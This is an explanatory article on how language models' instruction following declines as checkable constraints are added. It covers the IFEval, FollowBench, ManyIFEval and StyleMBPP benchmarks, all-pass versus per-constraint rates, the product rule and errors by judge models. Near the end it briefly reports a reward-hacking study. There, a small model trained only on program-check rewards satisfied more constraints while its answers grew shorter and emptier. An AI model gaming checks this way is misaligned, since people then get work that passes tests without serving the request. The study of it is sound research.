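# How far language models' instruction following degrades as constraints are added

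## What is counted when constraints are added one by one

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, writes text in response to a request, or prompt. Instruction following is its ability to meet the requirements in the prompt as well as address the topic. People usually set several requirements at once. For example, a firm may want its customer-service chatbot to give short answers in French, leave out prices and end with a fixed closing line. Since 2023 researchers have tested models by giving them a task, adding more and more requirements, and recording how often the response still meets them.

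A constraint is one checkable requirement on a response, such as a word limit or a required word. Here is one task as a tester might build it up, one constraint at a time:

- **One constraint:** Write a note about the office kettle. Use at most 60 words.
- **Two:** Write a note about the office kettle. Use at most 60 words. Include the word "limescale".
- **Three:** Write a note about the office kettle. Use at most 60 words. Include the word "limescale". Do not use commas.
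- **Four:** Write a note about the office kettle. Use at most 60 words. Include the word "limescale". Do not use commas. Write only in lowercase letters.

The task stays the same throughout, and none of the four constraints is hard on its own. Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025) point out in *When Instructions Multiply* that some researchers say "constraint" and others "instruction" for the same thing.

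### IFEval and the program check

All four kettle constraints are of types found in IFEval, the test on which much of this work builds. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* to avoid relying on slow, costly human raters or on another model's ratings. They left out requests such as a "funny tone", because readers disagree about what is funny, and chose 25 types of constraint that a short script can verify, including word counts, forbidden words, numbers of bullet points and exact closing phrases. Such a script, called a program check, applies a fixed rule and gives the same result every time.

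Zhou and colleagues made IFEval's 541 prompts by attaching one to three randomly chosen constraints to each base prompt. They used a language model to remove illogical combinations, such as five paragraphs in under twenty words, and then to vary the wording. Finally, they checked and edited the prompts by hand.

### Two rates from the same answers

With several constraints on each response, there are two natural things to count. The all-pass rate is the share of responses that satisfy every constraint. The per-constraint rate is the share of individual constraints satisfied, over all responses. Let m be the number of responses and n the number of constraints on each, and let sᵢⱼ be 1 if response i satisfies constraint j and 0 if it does not. Then:

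all-pass rate = (1/m) × Σᵢ (sᵢ₁ × sᵢ₂ × … × sᵢₙ)

per-constraint rate = (1/mn) × Σᵢ (sᵢ₁ + sᵢ₂ + … + sᵢₙ)

The multiplication in the first formula does the strict work, since a single 0 turns the whole product into 0. Suppose a model writes three kettle notes under all four constraints:

| Response | At most 60 words | "limescale" | No commas | Lowercase | Constraints met | All four met |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
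| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | yes |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | no |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | no |

The model met 10 of 12 constraints, a per-constraint rate of 0.83. Only one of the three responses, A, met all four of its constraints, so the all-pass rate is 0.33. If B's failure moved to C, so that C had both a comma and a capital letter, the per-constraint rate would still be 0.83, but the all-pass rate would double to 0.67. The gap between the two rates therefore depends on both the number of failures and how they are spread across the responses.

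Zhou and colleagues call these rates prompt-level and instruction-level accuracy. *FollowBench* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2023), a test that adds one constraint at a time up to five, calls them the hard and soft satisfaction rates. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, calls them "strict CSR" and "marginal CSR", and argues that the strict rate is the one that matters in deployment because all the constraints have to hold together. This is clearly true when another program reads the output and fails on one misplaced bracket, but less clearly true for the kettle note, since most colleagues would overlook a comma.

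When Zhou and colleagues tested GPT-4 in November 2023, its all-pass rate on IFEval was 76.89% and its per-constraint rate was 83.57%. Google's PaLM 2 S, a smaller model, scored 43.07% and 55.76%. Each figure is an average over prompts with one, two and three constraints, so a model that does equally well at every count could have the same score as one that is nearly perfect at one constraint and poor at three.

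Sorting IFEval's prompts by their number of constraints only partly solves the problem. Harada and colleagues object that the task changes along with the count, so a low score at three constraints could come from harder tasks. The cleaner design holds the task fixed, adds constraints in steps and plots either rate against their number to give a degradation curve. Jiang and colleagues used steps for a related purpose, to find the point at which a model starts to fail.

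### The product rule

Part of the shape of an all-pass curve is arithmetic. If a model satisfies each constraint with probability 0.95, independently of the others, it satisfies two together with probability 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90, and each further constraint multiplies the result by 0.95 again. In general, if the individual success rates are p₁, p₂, …, pₙ, the product rule gives a predicted all-pass rate of p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ, which reduces to pⁿ when all the rates equal p.

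| Success rate per constraint | 1 constraint | 5 | 10 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.01 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.08 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.61 |

Constraints in this table don't get harder as more are added. In the middle row, the fiftieth constraint has the same 0.95 chance of being met as the first, but the all-pass rate still drops below one half at the fourteenth constraint and is about 0.08 by the fiftieth. A steep drop in the all-pass rate is therefore not by itself evidence that a model becomes confused or overloaded.

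The product rule holds if failures are independent, meaning that a response that breaks one constraint is no more or less likely to break another. If every failure fell in the same 5% of responses, the all-pass rate would stay at 0.95 however many constraints the tester added. If no two failures fell in the same response, the rate would fall by 0.05 per constraint, reaching 0.75 at five constraints and zero at twenty. Vasileva measured how often pairs of constraints fail together and found an average correlation of 0.067, where 0 means no linear association and 1 means that they always fail together. The rule is therefore a reasonable first approximation, at least for the constraints in her test.

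Multiplying average per-constraint success rates can underestimate how often pooled results pass every constraint. Suppose one model satisfies each constraint with probability 0.99 and another with probability 0.50. Their average is 0.745, which gives about 0.05 when raised to the tenth power. But the first model passes all ten constraints 90% of the time and the second almost never, so their average all-pass rate is about 0.45. The same thing happens when a tester pools easy and hard prompts. An all-pass rate well above the product of the averaged rates may therefore show only that the average combines models or prompts with different success rates.

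### Why testers went past three constraints

The top IFEval scores are now close to the maximum. LLM Reference's *IFEval*, a page that tracks published scores, lists Sarvam-105B at 96.5% in November 2026, on the strict all-pass measure on which GPT-4 scored 76.89% three years earlier. The same page lists a model with only 1.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) at 96.7%. A comparison table from Qwen, Alibaba's model family, lists lower scores for much larger systems, including 94.8 for GPT-5.2 and 90.9 for Claude Opus 4.5. When a very small model can match or beat large ones, the test is no longer very useful for ranking them. *ComplexIF*, a harder test from November 2026, starts from the same observation, describing frontier models' IFEval scores as near perfect.

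Some of this is familiarity with the 25 types. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) introduced IFBench, a set of 58 new program-checked constraints, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions. Leading models of the time, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored below 50%. Pyatkin and colleagues also trained an 8-billion-parameter model with program checks as the reward, and it scored 92.2 on IFEval but only about 45 on the new constraints.

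New types of constraint restored the difficulty for a while. By November 2026, though, Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark* had the best model at 83.3%.

The other way to make a test harder is to put more constraints in each prompt, and the product rule shows why that separates strong models. If two models have success rates of 0.98 and 0.99 per constraint, their all-pass rates at two constraints are 0.96 and 0.98, a difference that a few hundred prompts can barely detect. At fifty constraints, the rates are 0.36 and 0.61. IFBench prompts have at most two constraints. *LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) lists later tests with maxima of 10, 20 and 40, and its own test goes up to 80.

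### The second cause of decline

So far, each constraint's success rate has been treated as fixed, but it may fall when other constraints are present. A model that reliably avoids commas in an ordinary note may use one when it must also meet a word count and follow a rule about capitals. In Vasileva's test of 15 models, the average success rate was about 71% for a constraint on its own and about 41% for a constraint that was one of eight.

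Even a slight decline in the success rate for each constraint greatly lowers the all-pass rate, because the lowered rates are multiplied together. If a single constraint is met 95% of the time, and each added constraint lowers the success rate of all of them by one percentage point, then each of ten constraints is met 86% of the time. The all-pass rate is then 22%, compared with 60% if each constraint were still met 95% of the time.

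Testers can separate the two causes by looking at the per-constraint curve. If it stays flat while the all-pass curve falls, independent failures adding up are enough to explain the fall. If it slopes downward, the model is following constraints less often when there are more of them. This works only if prompts with ten constraints use the same kinds of constraints as prompts with one. If testers add the harder constraints last, the curve will slope downward even if no constraint affects any other.

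An all-pass rate reported without the per-instruction rate doesn't show whether models follow each instruction less reliably as more are added. *SWE-IF* (2025), a study of programming tasks with added instructions, reports that most advanced models satisfy every instruction less than 50% of the time once there are three or more, and attributes the drop to per-instruction success rates multiplying together. Even the best models in the study score below 90% on a single instruction. Multiplication is enough to explain the drop for a model that scores 79% on one instruction, because its expected score on three is just under 50%. A model that starts at 90% should still score about 73% on three, so if it also falls below 50%, something else is contributing, such as harder instructions or interference between them.

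### Program checks and judge models

Everything above takes the scores of 1 and 0 as given. A program can assign them easily and consistently, but it checks only what its rule covers. *Evaluating Ill-Defined Tasks in Large Language Models* (2026) cites an IFEval prompt that asks for a story, told from a man's perspective and with some conversation, in which the letter "i" appears no more than twice. The script checks only how often that letter appears, so a response of one letter would pass.

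Scripts also reject good answers. Zhou and colleagues describe an email that ends with the required sentence in bold, so an exact match fails because of the formatting marks. They added a loose check that retests the response with every combination of the bold marks, the first line and the last line removed, and accepts it if any version passes. This raised GPT-4's all-pass rate from 76.89% to 79.30%. But the loose check can also accept wrong answers, because removing the first line can bring an overlong answer under its word limit.

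A simple script can't check tone, or whether the model wrote a story at all, so many testers use a judge model, a language model asked to decide whether a response satisfies a constraint. Judges make mistakes too, and Harada and colleagues found that theirs inflated the scores. *IF-RewardBench* (2026) compares 22 judges on how well they rank responses. The best, Gemini 3 Pro, reached a rank correlation of 0.609 with the reference ranking, where 1 would be perfect agreement, compared with 0.755 for humans. Judges also did worse as the number of constraints rose, which makes a degradation curve harder to interpret because the judge's error changes with the same variable the tester is studying.

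Small marking errors compound across constraints, just as a model's own failures do. If a judge misses half of all violations and makes no other mistakes, a true per-constraint success rate of 0.95 is measured as 0.975, and the all-pass rate at fifty constraints is measured as 0.28 instead of 0.08. A script can also wrongly reject compliant answers. If it does so one time in a hundred, independently for each constraint, a model that never breaks a constraint will score 0.61 at fifty.

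## FollowBench: one constraint at a time, up to five

Unlike IFEval, FollowBench adds constraints one at a time. Jiang and colleagues took 164 initial instructions and made five versions of each, with one to five added constraints, for a total of 820 instructions. They call the number of added constraints the level.

One of the initial instructions gives three short passages about dogs and asks for three more domestic animals. Its level-5 version sets five conditions, and the lower levels build up to it:

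- **Level 1:** The animals are not dogs.
- **Level 2:** They also weigh less than 100 kg.
- **Level 3:** They can also swim.
- **Level 4:** They also have four legs.
- **Level 5:** They are also hairy.

At level 5, GPT-4 named two breeds of cat and the American mink, and met all five conditions. WizardLM-13B, a much smaller open model, named cats, rabbits and hamsters. It met four of the conditions but failed the third, because hamsters are not natural swimmers.

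Jiang and colleagues used language models, including GPT-4, to write many of the constraints. For some open-ended questions, they had GPT-4 rewrite the instruction to add one constraint, using 10 to 20 more words, and then repeated the step on the result. They chose the most relevant and difficult rewrites by hand. Two annotators checked that each constraint was valid and belonged to its category, and a third settled any disagreement.

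### What one more level adds

The instructions fall into five categories and a sixth set that mixes them. The categories differ in what changes from one level to the next and in how much performance drops. The last two columns show GPT-4's all-pass rate at the lowest and highest levels.

| Category | Instructions | What one more level adds | GPT-4, level 1 | GPT-4, level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
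| Content | 125 | A narrower condition on the answer, or more to extract from a text | 84.0% | 72.0% |
| Situation | 110 | Another detail of the user's circumstances, or a longer reasoning problem | 90.0% | 50.0% |
| Style | 150 | Another demand on tone or manner, such as humor | 96.7% | 90.0% |
| Format | 150 | Another demand on layout, length or grammar | 90.0% | 80.0% |
| Example | 200 | Another misleading pattern among the worked examples | 87.5% | 42.5% |
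| Mixed | 85 | A further constraint, drawn from several of the categories above | 60.0% | 40.0% |

In the Example category, every level has one requirement, and higher levels make it harder to identify by adding layouts. Each prompt contains five solved examples followed by a new question. At level 1, all five examples share one layout, such as starting every answer with "Response:". At level 3, they use three different question layouts, each paired with its own answer layout, and the model has to answer in the layout paired with that of the new question. Each response in this category gets a single pass or fail, so each model's all-pass rate equals its per-constraint rate at every level.

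Half of the Situation instructions have a similar problem. They are reasoning tasks, such as math word problems, coding exercises and puzzles about the order of objects. Each higher level of an ordering puzzle adds another object and a description of where it stands. This makes the question harder, but the model still has to give just one correct answer.

GPT-4's average all-pass rate fell by 22.8 points between level 1 and level 5, and the Example and Situation categories account for about 14 of those points. In the Style category, where each level does add a requirement, the rate fell by less than seven points.

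### Marking the open-ended answers

FollowBench uses programs to score responses to instructions that have a definite answer, and GPT-4 to judge responses to the open-ended ones, which make up nearly half the benchmark. Many of the constraints in the open-ended instructions are written into a sentence instead of a numbered list, so GPT-4 first has to identify them. To help with this, the prompt gives the initial instruction, then the version with one constraint, then the version with two, and so on up to the level being tested, followed by the model's response. GPT-4 must name the added constraints, decide whether the response satisfies each one, and finish with a list of YES and NO verdicts.

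To test this method, three experts decided whether each of 100 responses met all of its constraints. The responses came from four models and covered all five levels. The judge agreed with the experts' majority verdict in 88% of cases. Agreement dropped to 79% when the prompt left out the earlier versions of the instruction. It was only 67% with a standard prompt for rating overall quality from 0 to 10, where anything above 5 counted as a pass.

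The experts agreed among themselves 85% of the time, slightly less than the judge agreed with their majority. That does not make the judge better than an expert, because a majority of three is less variable than any one member and so is easier to agree with than another individual. With 100 responses across five levels, there were only about 20 per level, too few to tell whether the judge became less accurate as constraints were added.

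An overall agreement figure can also hide a judge's weakness at catching violations. In *IF-RewardBench*, the best judge, Gemini 3 Pro, had an F1 score of 0.909 for recognizing satisfied constraints but only 0.681 for violated ones. F1 penalizes both missed cases and false alarms, and a perfect score is 1. Human annotators were also worse at recognizing violations, scoring 0.923 for satisfied constraints and 0.744 for violated ones.

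FollowBench used the same version of GPT-4 as the judge and as one of the 13 models it tested, so GPT-4 graded its own open-ended answers and may have favored them.

### Consistent satisfaction levels

Besides the two rates, Jiang and colleagues wanted a measure of how far up the levels a model gets before it first fails. They call it consistent satisfaction levels, or CSL. Let g be the number of initial instructions, and let Sᵢₙ be 1 if the model satisfies every constraint of instruction i at level n, and 0 if it does not. Then:

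CSL = (1/g) × Σᵢ argmaxₗ (l × Sᵢ₁ × Sᵢ₂ × … × Sᵢₗ)

For each instruction, the argmax picks the level l that gives the largest value in the brackets. Suppose a model passes levels 1, 2, 4 and 5 of one instruction but fails level 3:

| Level l | Result | Value in the brackets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | pass | 1 × 1 = 1 |
| 2 | pass | 2 × 1 × 1 = 2 |
| 3 | fail | 3 × 1 × 1 × 0 = 0 |
| 4 | pass | 4 × 1 × 1 × 0 × 1 = 0 |
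| 5 | pass | 5 × 1 × 1 × 0 × 1 × 1 = 0 |

The largest value is at level 2, so the instruction scores 2, and the passes at levels 4 and 5 don't add to the score. Passing all five levels scores 5. If a model fails level 1, every value in the brackets is 0 and the formula doesn't determine a clear score. Some published scores are 0.0, so Jiang and colleagues evidently count this case as 0.

### Results for 13 models of 2023

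Jiang and colleagues tested only models from 2023, so the results are now mainly of historical interest. The table ranks the models by CSL and gives the all-pass rate at each level as an unweighted average over the six sets of instructions.

| Model | CSL | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 3.3 | 84.7% | 75.6% | 70.8% | 73.9% | 61.9% |
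| GPT-3.5 (November 2023) | 2.9 | 80.3% | 68.0% | 68.6% | 61.1% | 53.2% |
| Qwen-Chat-72B | 2.4 | 73.8% | 63.3% | 54.3% | 45.2% | 39.9% |
| WizardLM-13B | 2.2 | 68.8% | 64.1% | 53.1% | 40.8% | 35.8% |
| LLaMA2-Chat-13B | 2.2 | 57.0% | 56.0% | 50.4% | 44.4% | 38.1% |
| Vicuna-13B | 2.1 | 71.2% | 60.2% | 49.6% | 40.6% | 34.0% |
| LLaMA2-Chat-70B | 2.1 | 59.9% | 53.3% | 46.0% | 40.2% | 37.9% |
| Qwen-Chat-14B | 1.9 | 62.8% | 56.2% | 47.7% | 38.7% | 30.9% |
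| LLaMA2-Chat-7B | 1.9 | 58.0% | 51.3% | 47.4% | 39.5% | 35.3% |
| Vicuna-7B | 1.7 | 60.8% | 52.0% | 42.2% | 33.3% | 23.9% |
| ChatGLM3-6B | 1.6 | 60.9% | 46.6% | 36.7% | 27.8% | 21.4% |
| Qwen-Chat-7B | 1.5 | 55.9% | 51.7% | 38.7% | 33.1% | 23.3% |
| Baichuan2-Chat-7B | 1.4 | 58.3% | 46.1% | 40.7% | 30.4% | 25.5% |

Every model did worse at level 5 than at level 1. The ranking also differs from a ranking by general quality. WizardLM-13B beat GPT-3.5 on AlpacaEval, a test of overall answer quality, but its CSL was 2.2, compared with 2.9 for GPT-3.5.

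The per-constraint rates also fell, from 84.7% to 72.3% for GPT-4 and from 60.9% to 45.0% for ChatGLM3-6B. Part of the drop comes from the Example and reasoning tasks, which get harder by design. GPT-4's per-constraint rate in Style was 96.7% at level 1 and 98.0% at level 5, and its rate in Format shows no clear decline either. Weaker models did decline in Format, with Vicuna-7B falling from 80.0% to 67.3%. Style and Format are the two categories where a level comes closest to meaning one more checkable requirement, and GPT-4's results there show little sign that the constraints interfered with each other.

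Jiang and colleagues concluded from the CSL scores that even the most sophisticated models "are limited to following instructions with about three constraints". They put the upper bound at approximately three added constraints for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 and about two for the open models. Jiang's 2025 doctoral thesis, *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models*, repeats the conclusion, based on the same 13 models.

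### Was GPT-4's limit three constraints?

The level-5 results give the simplest reason for doubt. GPT-4 satisfied all five constraints in 61.9% of instructions at that level, and GPT-3.5 did so in 53.2%. If a model's limit is the point at which it starts to fail more often than it succeeds, both models' limits are above five constraints. By the same standard, Qwen-Chat-72B reached its limit between levels 3 and 4, and ChatGLM3-6B between levels 1 and 2.

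GPT-4 failed 15.3% of the instructions at level 1, and each of those scores 0 out of a possible 5. These failures account for 0.77 of the 1.7 points by which its CSL of 3.3 fell short of a perfect score, or nearly half. Because they happened with only one constraint, they aren't evidence of how many constraints GPT-4 could handle, and the 3.3 shouldn't be read as meaning that it typically managed three and broke down at the fourth. For LLaMA2-Chat-13B, level 1 failures account for over three quarters of the shortfall, partly because it failed every Example instruction at every level.

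The average CSL also combines very different results across constraint categories. GPT-4 scored 4.3 in Style, 4.1 in Format, 3.5 in both Content and Situation, 2.4 in Example and 1.9 in the mixed set. LLaMA2-Chat-70B's overall CSL was 2.1, but it scored 4.1 in Style and 0.0 in Example.

#### Some instructions were easy at every level

The CSL can also be written as a sum: the share of instructions that pass level 1, plus the share that pass levels 1 and 2, plus the share that pass levels 1 to 3, and so on up to 5. If the levels were independent, the product rule would give, for GPT-4:

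0.847 + (0.847 × 0.756) + (0.847 × 0.756 × 0.708) + … ≈ 0.85 + 0.64 + 0.45 + 0.34 + 0.21 ≈ 2.5

GPT-4 actually scored 3.3. Some of the gap comes from pooling easy and hard categories in the average. Repeating the calculation within each category and averaging the results gives about 2.7. The rest must come from differences between individual instructions, some of which were easy for GPT-4 at every level while others were hard at every level.

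So the initial instruction mattered a great deal, alongside the number of constraints. The level rates also give a minimum for the share of instructions that GPT-4 passed at all five levels. The first four terms of the sum can be at most 0.847, 0.756, 0.708 and 0.708, because no more instructions can pass levels 1 to 4 than pass level 3 alone. These terms total at most 3.02, so the fifth, which is the share that passed all five levels, must be at least 0.28 to bring the average to 3.3. GPT-4 therefore passed every level for at least roughly a quarter of the instructions, and failed at the first level for 15%.

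Because a model's results on the five versions of an instruction are correlated, FollowBench's 820 instructions provide less evidence than 820 unrelated ones would.

It also means that two models with identical degradation curves can have very different CSLs. With the same five level rates, GPT-4's CSL could have been as low as 1.8 if its failures had been spread over as many instructions as possible, or as high as 3.6 if they had been concentrated in the same ones.

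#### Failing at one level and passing at a higher one

In more than half of the cases where GPT-4 failed an instruction, it later passed a version with more constraints. This is evidence against a fixed limit, under which a model that failed at level 3 would also fail at levels 4 and 5. Jiang and colleagues measured this with failure consistency, the percentage of failures that are followed by failure at every higher level, which was 42.2% for GPT-4.

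Where the constraints are cumulative, this is strong evidence against a fixed limit. A response that satisfies all four constraints at level 4 also satisfies the three at level 3, so when GPT-4 failed level 3 but passed level 4, it could have written an answer that passed both. Something other than the number of constraints must have caused the failure, such as the wording, an unlucky choice early in the response or a mistake by the judge.

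Failure consistency was higher for the weaker models. Jiang and colleagues suggest that stronger models are less sensitive to the number of constraints and can therefore recover at higher levels. A simpler explanation is that a model that passes most instructions at every level is likely to pass a later one even if it failed an earlier one. The right-hand column below shows the failure consistency that each model's pass rates at each level would produce if the levels were independent.

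| Model | Failure consistency | Expected if levels were independent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 42.2% | 14% |
| WizardLM-13B | 57.3% | 37% |
| Vicuna-7B | 61.8% | 47% |
| ChatGLM3-6B | 64.0% | 52% |

Compared with this baseline, GPT-4's failures were the most persistent of the four models. This fits the earlier finding that GPT-4 did well or badly on particular instructions, and does not support the idea that it recovered better.

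The CSL stops counting at the first failure, so it handles such recoveries badly and is sensitive to marking errors. If a judge wrongly failed 12% of a flawless model's responses, at random, the model would have a CSL of 0.88 + 0.77 + 0.68 + 0.60 + 0.53, or about 3.5 instead of 5. The real effect in FollowBench is probably smaller, since programs mark about half of the instructions and some of the judge's errors go the other way. Still, a judge that is right 88% of the time can't reliably distinguish a model that breaks down after three constraints from one that doesn't break down.

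#### The rise between levels 3 and 4

GPT-4's average rises from 70.8% at level 3 to 73.9% at level 4, where the supposed limit lies. The rise comes mainly from the mixed set, where its all-pass rate went from 40.0% to 66.7%. That set has only 17 instructions per level, and GPT-4's percentages there are all whole fifteenths, which suggests that Jiang and colleagues scored it on 15 of them. If so, it went from 6 passes to 10. Each category counts for a sixth of the average, so these four extra passes raised it by 4.4 points, more than the overall rise of 3.1. With samples this small, each level's average has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so chance alone could explain the rise.

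A Chinese version of the test supports this reading. Jiang and colleagues built it in the same way, with 790 instructions. GPT-4's rates fell with each added constraint, from 86.7% to 83.9%, 68.7%, 67.0% and 61.1%. Its CSL was 3.1, close to its English score. GPT-3.5's CSL dropped from 2.9 in English to 2.2 in Chinese, so its apparent limit of three constraints was closer to two in Chinese.

### FollowBench scores in 2026

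In 2026, FollowBench appears mainly in papers on training methods, which use it to compare small models before and after training. Scores for leading models are harder to find. *SEIF* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2026) reported an average all-pass rate of 68.9% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 70.4% for GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Both are below the 73.4% that Jiang and colleagues reported for GPT-4 in 2023.

Instruction following probably didn't get worse over those years. In the same comparison, Claude Opus 4.7 beat GPT-4o on all five of the other tests, including IFEval (89.1% against 84.8%) and AgentIF, a test built around the long instructions given to AI agents (66.1% against 58.5%). The older model led only on FollowBench, by 1.5 points. Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, ran FollowBench three times on each of their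 models and found standard deviations of up to 1.9 points, so a 1.5-point gap between two models could easily be noise.

Small models now score about as well as the best models of 2023. Yoon and colleagues found a CSL of 3.1 for Qwen3-4B, which has 4 billion parameters, and 3.2 when it reasoned before answering. After further training with their method, the reasoning version reached 3.3, matching GPT-4's score from three years earlier.

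| Model | Tested by | Average all-pass rate | CSL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | Jiang and colleagues | 73.4% | 3.3 |
| GPT-4o | Ren and colleagues | 70.4% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Ren and colleagues | 68.9% | – |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning, after further training | Yoon and colleagues | 70.4% | 3.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning | Yoon and colleagues | 67.7% | 3.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | Yoon and colleagues | 64.7% | 3.1 |
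| Qwen3-1.7B | Yoon and colleagues | 53.8% | 2.5 |

Comparisons between rows from different papers are risky, though. *LsrIF*, an earlier paper by the first group (Ren, He and colleagues, 2026), reports an average all-pass rate of 56.4% for Qwen3-8B. That is eight points lower than Yoon and colleagues found for a model from the same family that is half the size. Different settings or a different judge could explain the gap. Jiang and colleagues used a 2023 version of GPT-4 to mark the open-ended answers, while *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026) uses GPT-4o-mini, a smaller and cheaper model.

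FollowBench scores still separate small models within a single paper. Ren and colleagues' results in *SEIF* range from 34.6% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model to 55.1% for a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family. FollowBench also detects some effects of training that program checks miss. When Yoon and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B with program checks as the only reward, it satisfied more of the constraints in IFBench, but its answers got shorter and emptier, and its CSL on FollowBench fell from 2.5 to 2.3. When they added a reward for staying close to a natural answer to the request, its CSL rose to 2.8.

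The top scores on FollowBench are about 30 points below the maximum, while those on IFEval are close to it. Even with that room to improve, the newer of two leading models scored no higher than the older one. Adding constraints beyond five would show where such models break down, as long as each level really adds a requirement and the marking is reliable enough to count the failures.

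## ManyIFEval and StyleMBPP: a fixed task with up to ten checked instructions

In 2025 Harada and colleagues built two tests that avoid FollowBench's uneven levels and its reliance on a judge model. In ManyIFEval, models write text under one to ten constraints, and in StyleMBPP they write Python code under one to six. In both tests, the task description stays the same as constraints are added, each constraint count has the same number of prompts, and a program checks every constraint.

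### 216 writing tasks and 500 coding problems

For ManyIFEval, Harada and colleagues took 216 task descriptions from IFEval and made ten prompts from each, 2,160 in total. They kept 15 of IFEval's 25 constraint types, dropping those that were hard to combine with others, such as writing in a particular language, and those that models rarely met even alone, such as starting a certain paragraph with a certain word. A script combined the remaining types only in sets that a single response can satisfy, so no prompt includes both the all-capitals and all-lowercase constraints.

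One prompt with five constraints asks for a blog post about sleeping well. The post must have exactly two bullet points, at least six uses of the letter m, at least two placeholders in square brackets and at least 400 words, and must avoid the words "reason" and "review". GPT-4o failed because it used more than two bullet points.

StyleMBPP adds style rules to 500 problems from MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises that come with test cases. There are only six rules, so every six-rule prompt has the same ones. The table shows how often GPT-4o followed each rule when it was the only one in the prompt.

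| Rule | GPT-4o, rule given alone |
|---|---|
| Include the MIT License notice | 100% |
| Indent with exactly two spaces | 100% |
| Describe each function in a docstring (a note inside the code) | 100% |
| Don't use == or != to compare with True, False or None | 99.2% |
| Keep every line to 79 characters or fewer | 86.8% |
| Use variable names of at least three characters | 79.4% |

*VCIFBench* (2026), a test of video understanding, shows the problems that can arise without a fixed task and equal samples. It groups its prompts by the number of constraints they happen to contain. Across ten models, the all-pass rate falls from 57.08% at two constraints to 7.50% at eight, but only 12 prompts have eight constraints. Gemini 3 Pro does better at five constraints than at four because the four-constraint prompts include harder types.

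Harada and colleagues tested ten models from 2024 and early 2025, which newer ones have since replaced. The scores are out of date, but the experiment is still useful for showing why all-pass rates fall.

### Separating the two causes of decline

GPT-4o satisfied every constraint in 94% of ManyIFEval responses when given one constraint, but in only 21% when given ten. The share of individual constraints it satisfied fell much less, from 94% to 85%.

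If GPT-4o had still met each of the ten constraints 94% of the time, the product rule would give an all-pass rate of 0.94¹⁰, or 0.54. Compounding alone therefore accounts for a fall of 0.40, from 0.94 to 0.54. The remaining fall of 0.33 is the effect of load, meaning that GPT-4o meets each constraint less often when there are nine others. With the lower rate of 85%, the product rule gives 0.85¹⁰, or 0.20, which is close to the observed 0.21.

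The same calculation for other models shows how much the effect of load varies:

| Model | Per-constraint rate, 1 constraint | Per-constraint rate, 10 constraints | Predicted all-pass rate without load | Predicted all-pass rate with load | Actual all-pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini (high reasoning effort) | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
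| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.38 |
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.06 | 0.02 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Qwen2.5-72B did equally well with one constraint, but with ten, Claude followed every constraint on 48% of prompts and Qwen on only 2%, so almost all of that gap comes from the added constraints. Models that reasoned before answering also degraded less. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, followed all ten constraints twice as often as DeepSeek-V3, and its reasoning goes through them one by one. Raising o3-mini's reasoning effort from low to high increased the share of prompts on which it followed every constraint from 53% to 78%.

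#### Checking the split constraint by constraint

This split depends on the mix of constraint types staying the same as the count rises, because the types vary a lot in difficulty. With only one constraint to follow, GPT-4o avoided commas in every response but used a particular letter the required number of times in only 62%.

Harada and colleagues also made predictions that account for the mix of constraint types, by multiplying the success rates of the types in each prompt. With rates measured for each constraint on its own, the predictions for ten constraints were off by an average of 0.34 across six models. Those models' actual all-pass rates averaged only 0.19, so most of the error must have come from predicting too much success. With rates measured alongside nine other constraints, the error dropped to 0.02. Load therefore has a real effect that a change in the mix can't explain.

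The 0.02 is less impressive as a forecast, because a tester must first run prompts with ten constraints to get the rates. Predictions are also easily close for a model that almost never passes, and three of the six models had all-pass rates of 0.04 or lower.

Load matters less with fewer constraints. In an earlier paper, *大規模言語モデルにおける複数の指示追従成功率を個々の指示追従成功率から推定する* (2025), the same team used success rates measured in isolation to predict GPT-4o's all-pass rate on new combinations of three constraints. The predicted rate was 0.652, and the actual rate was 0.619. The paper suggests that failures are close to independent because the constraints don't contradict each other and many apply at different points in the response. For example, a license notice goes at the top of a file, while the rule on variable names matters only when the model names a variable.

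On StyleMBPP, GPT-4o's all-pass rate fell almost entirely because each added rule was another chance to fail. The all-pass rate dropped from 0.93 with one rule to 0.68 with six, while the per-constraint rate barely changed, from 0.93 to 0.94. Multiplying the six success rates in the table of rules also gives 0.68.

### One rule that fell from 97% to 2%

Other models did far worse than GPT-4o on StyleMBPP, largely because of the line-length rule. When the 79-character limit was the only rule, Gemini 1.5 Pro followed it 99% of the time, but this dropped to 20% when the other five rules were added. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 97% to 2%.

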